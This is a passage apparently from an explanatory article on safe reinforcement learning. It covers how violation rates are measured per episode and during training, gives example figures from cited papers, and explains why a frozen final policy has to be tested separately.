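That share is not the entry probability either, because an episode with 100 unsafe steps still counts as safe. If no episode has a cost above 1,000, the figures without noise imply only that at least about 10% of episodes entered an unsafe state. For a simulated ant under small adversarial disturbances, raising the cost threshold from 25 to 50 to 100 lowered the average upper bound on the failure rate from 80% to 38% to 3%. Training had limited the average cost to 25.

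Some papers report both quantities. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) gives the share of simulated traffic encounters with at least one violation and the average number of violations. A histogram of N would be better, because readers could use it to compute both quantities and any excess over a budget.

### Violations during training

A policy can be safe at the end of training even if it committed many violations during training. The usual measure of safety during training is the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the number of training steps. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration*, two algorithms, SAC-Lag and SAC-LB, ended with an average cost of 0 on the easiest Circle2D level. Their cost rates during training were 0.11 and 0.09 respectively, or about 110,000 and 90,000 unsafe steps per million. WCSAC had the lowest cost rate, 0.08, but its final policies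 averaged 1.65 unsafe steps per episode.

Violations during training in a simulator harm nobody, so only the final policy matters there. On a real robot every violation counts, and even a strict per-episode limit can allow many over the course of training. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues keeps the probability of entering an unsafe state below δ from the first episode, but with δ = 0.01, 10,000 training episodes could still include nearly 100 entries on average.

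Safety during training is much harder to guarantee without advance knowledge of the hazards. Mestres and colleagues derive how many episodes each update needs for the limit to hold approximately throughout training. This count grows with the number of weights in the policy and with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted sampling error. For a network with 100,000 weights, ε = 0.01, gradient estimates between −1 and 1 for each weight, and 99% confidence over 1,000 updates, the formula gives about 49 billion episodes per update.

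Training records cannot replace a test of the final policy, because they mix results from many policies. A long run of episodes without unsafe states near the end of training may come mostly from earlier versions, and the policy may have chosen its actions more randomly during training than it will in use. The engineer therefore has to freeze the version that will be installed and count only the test episodes run with that version.
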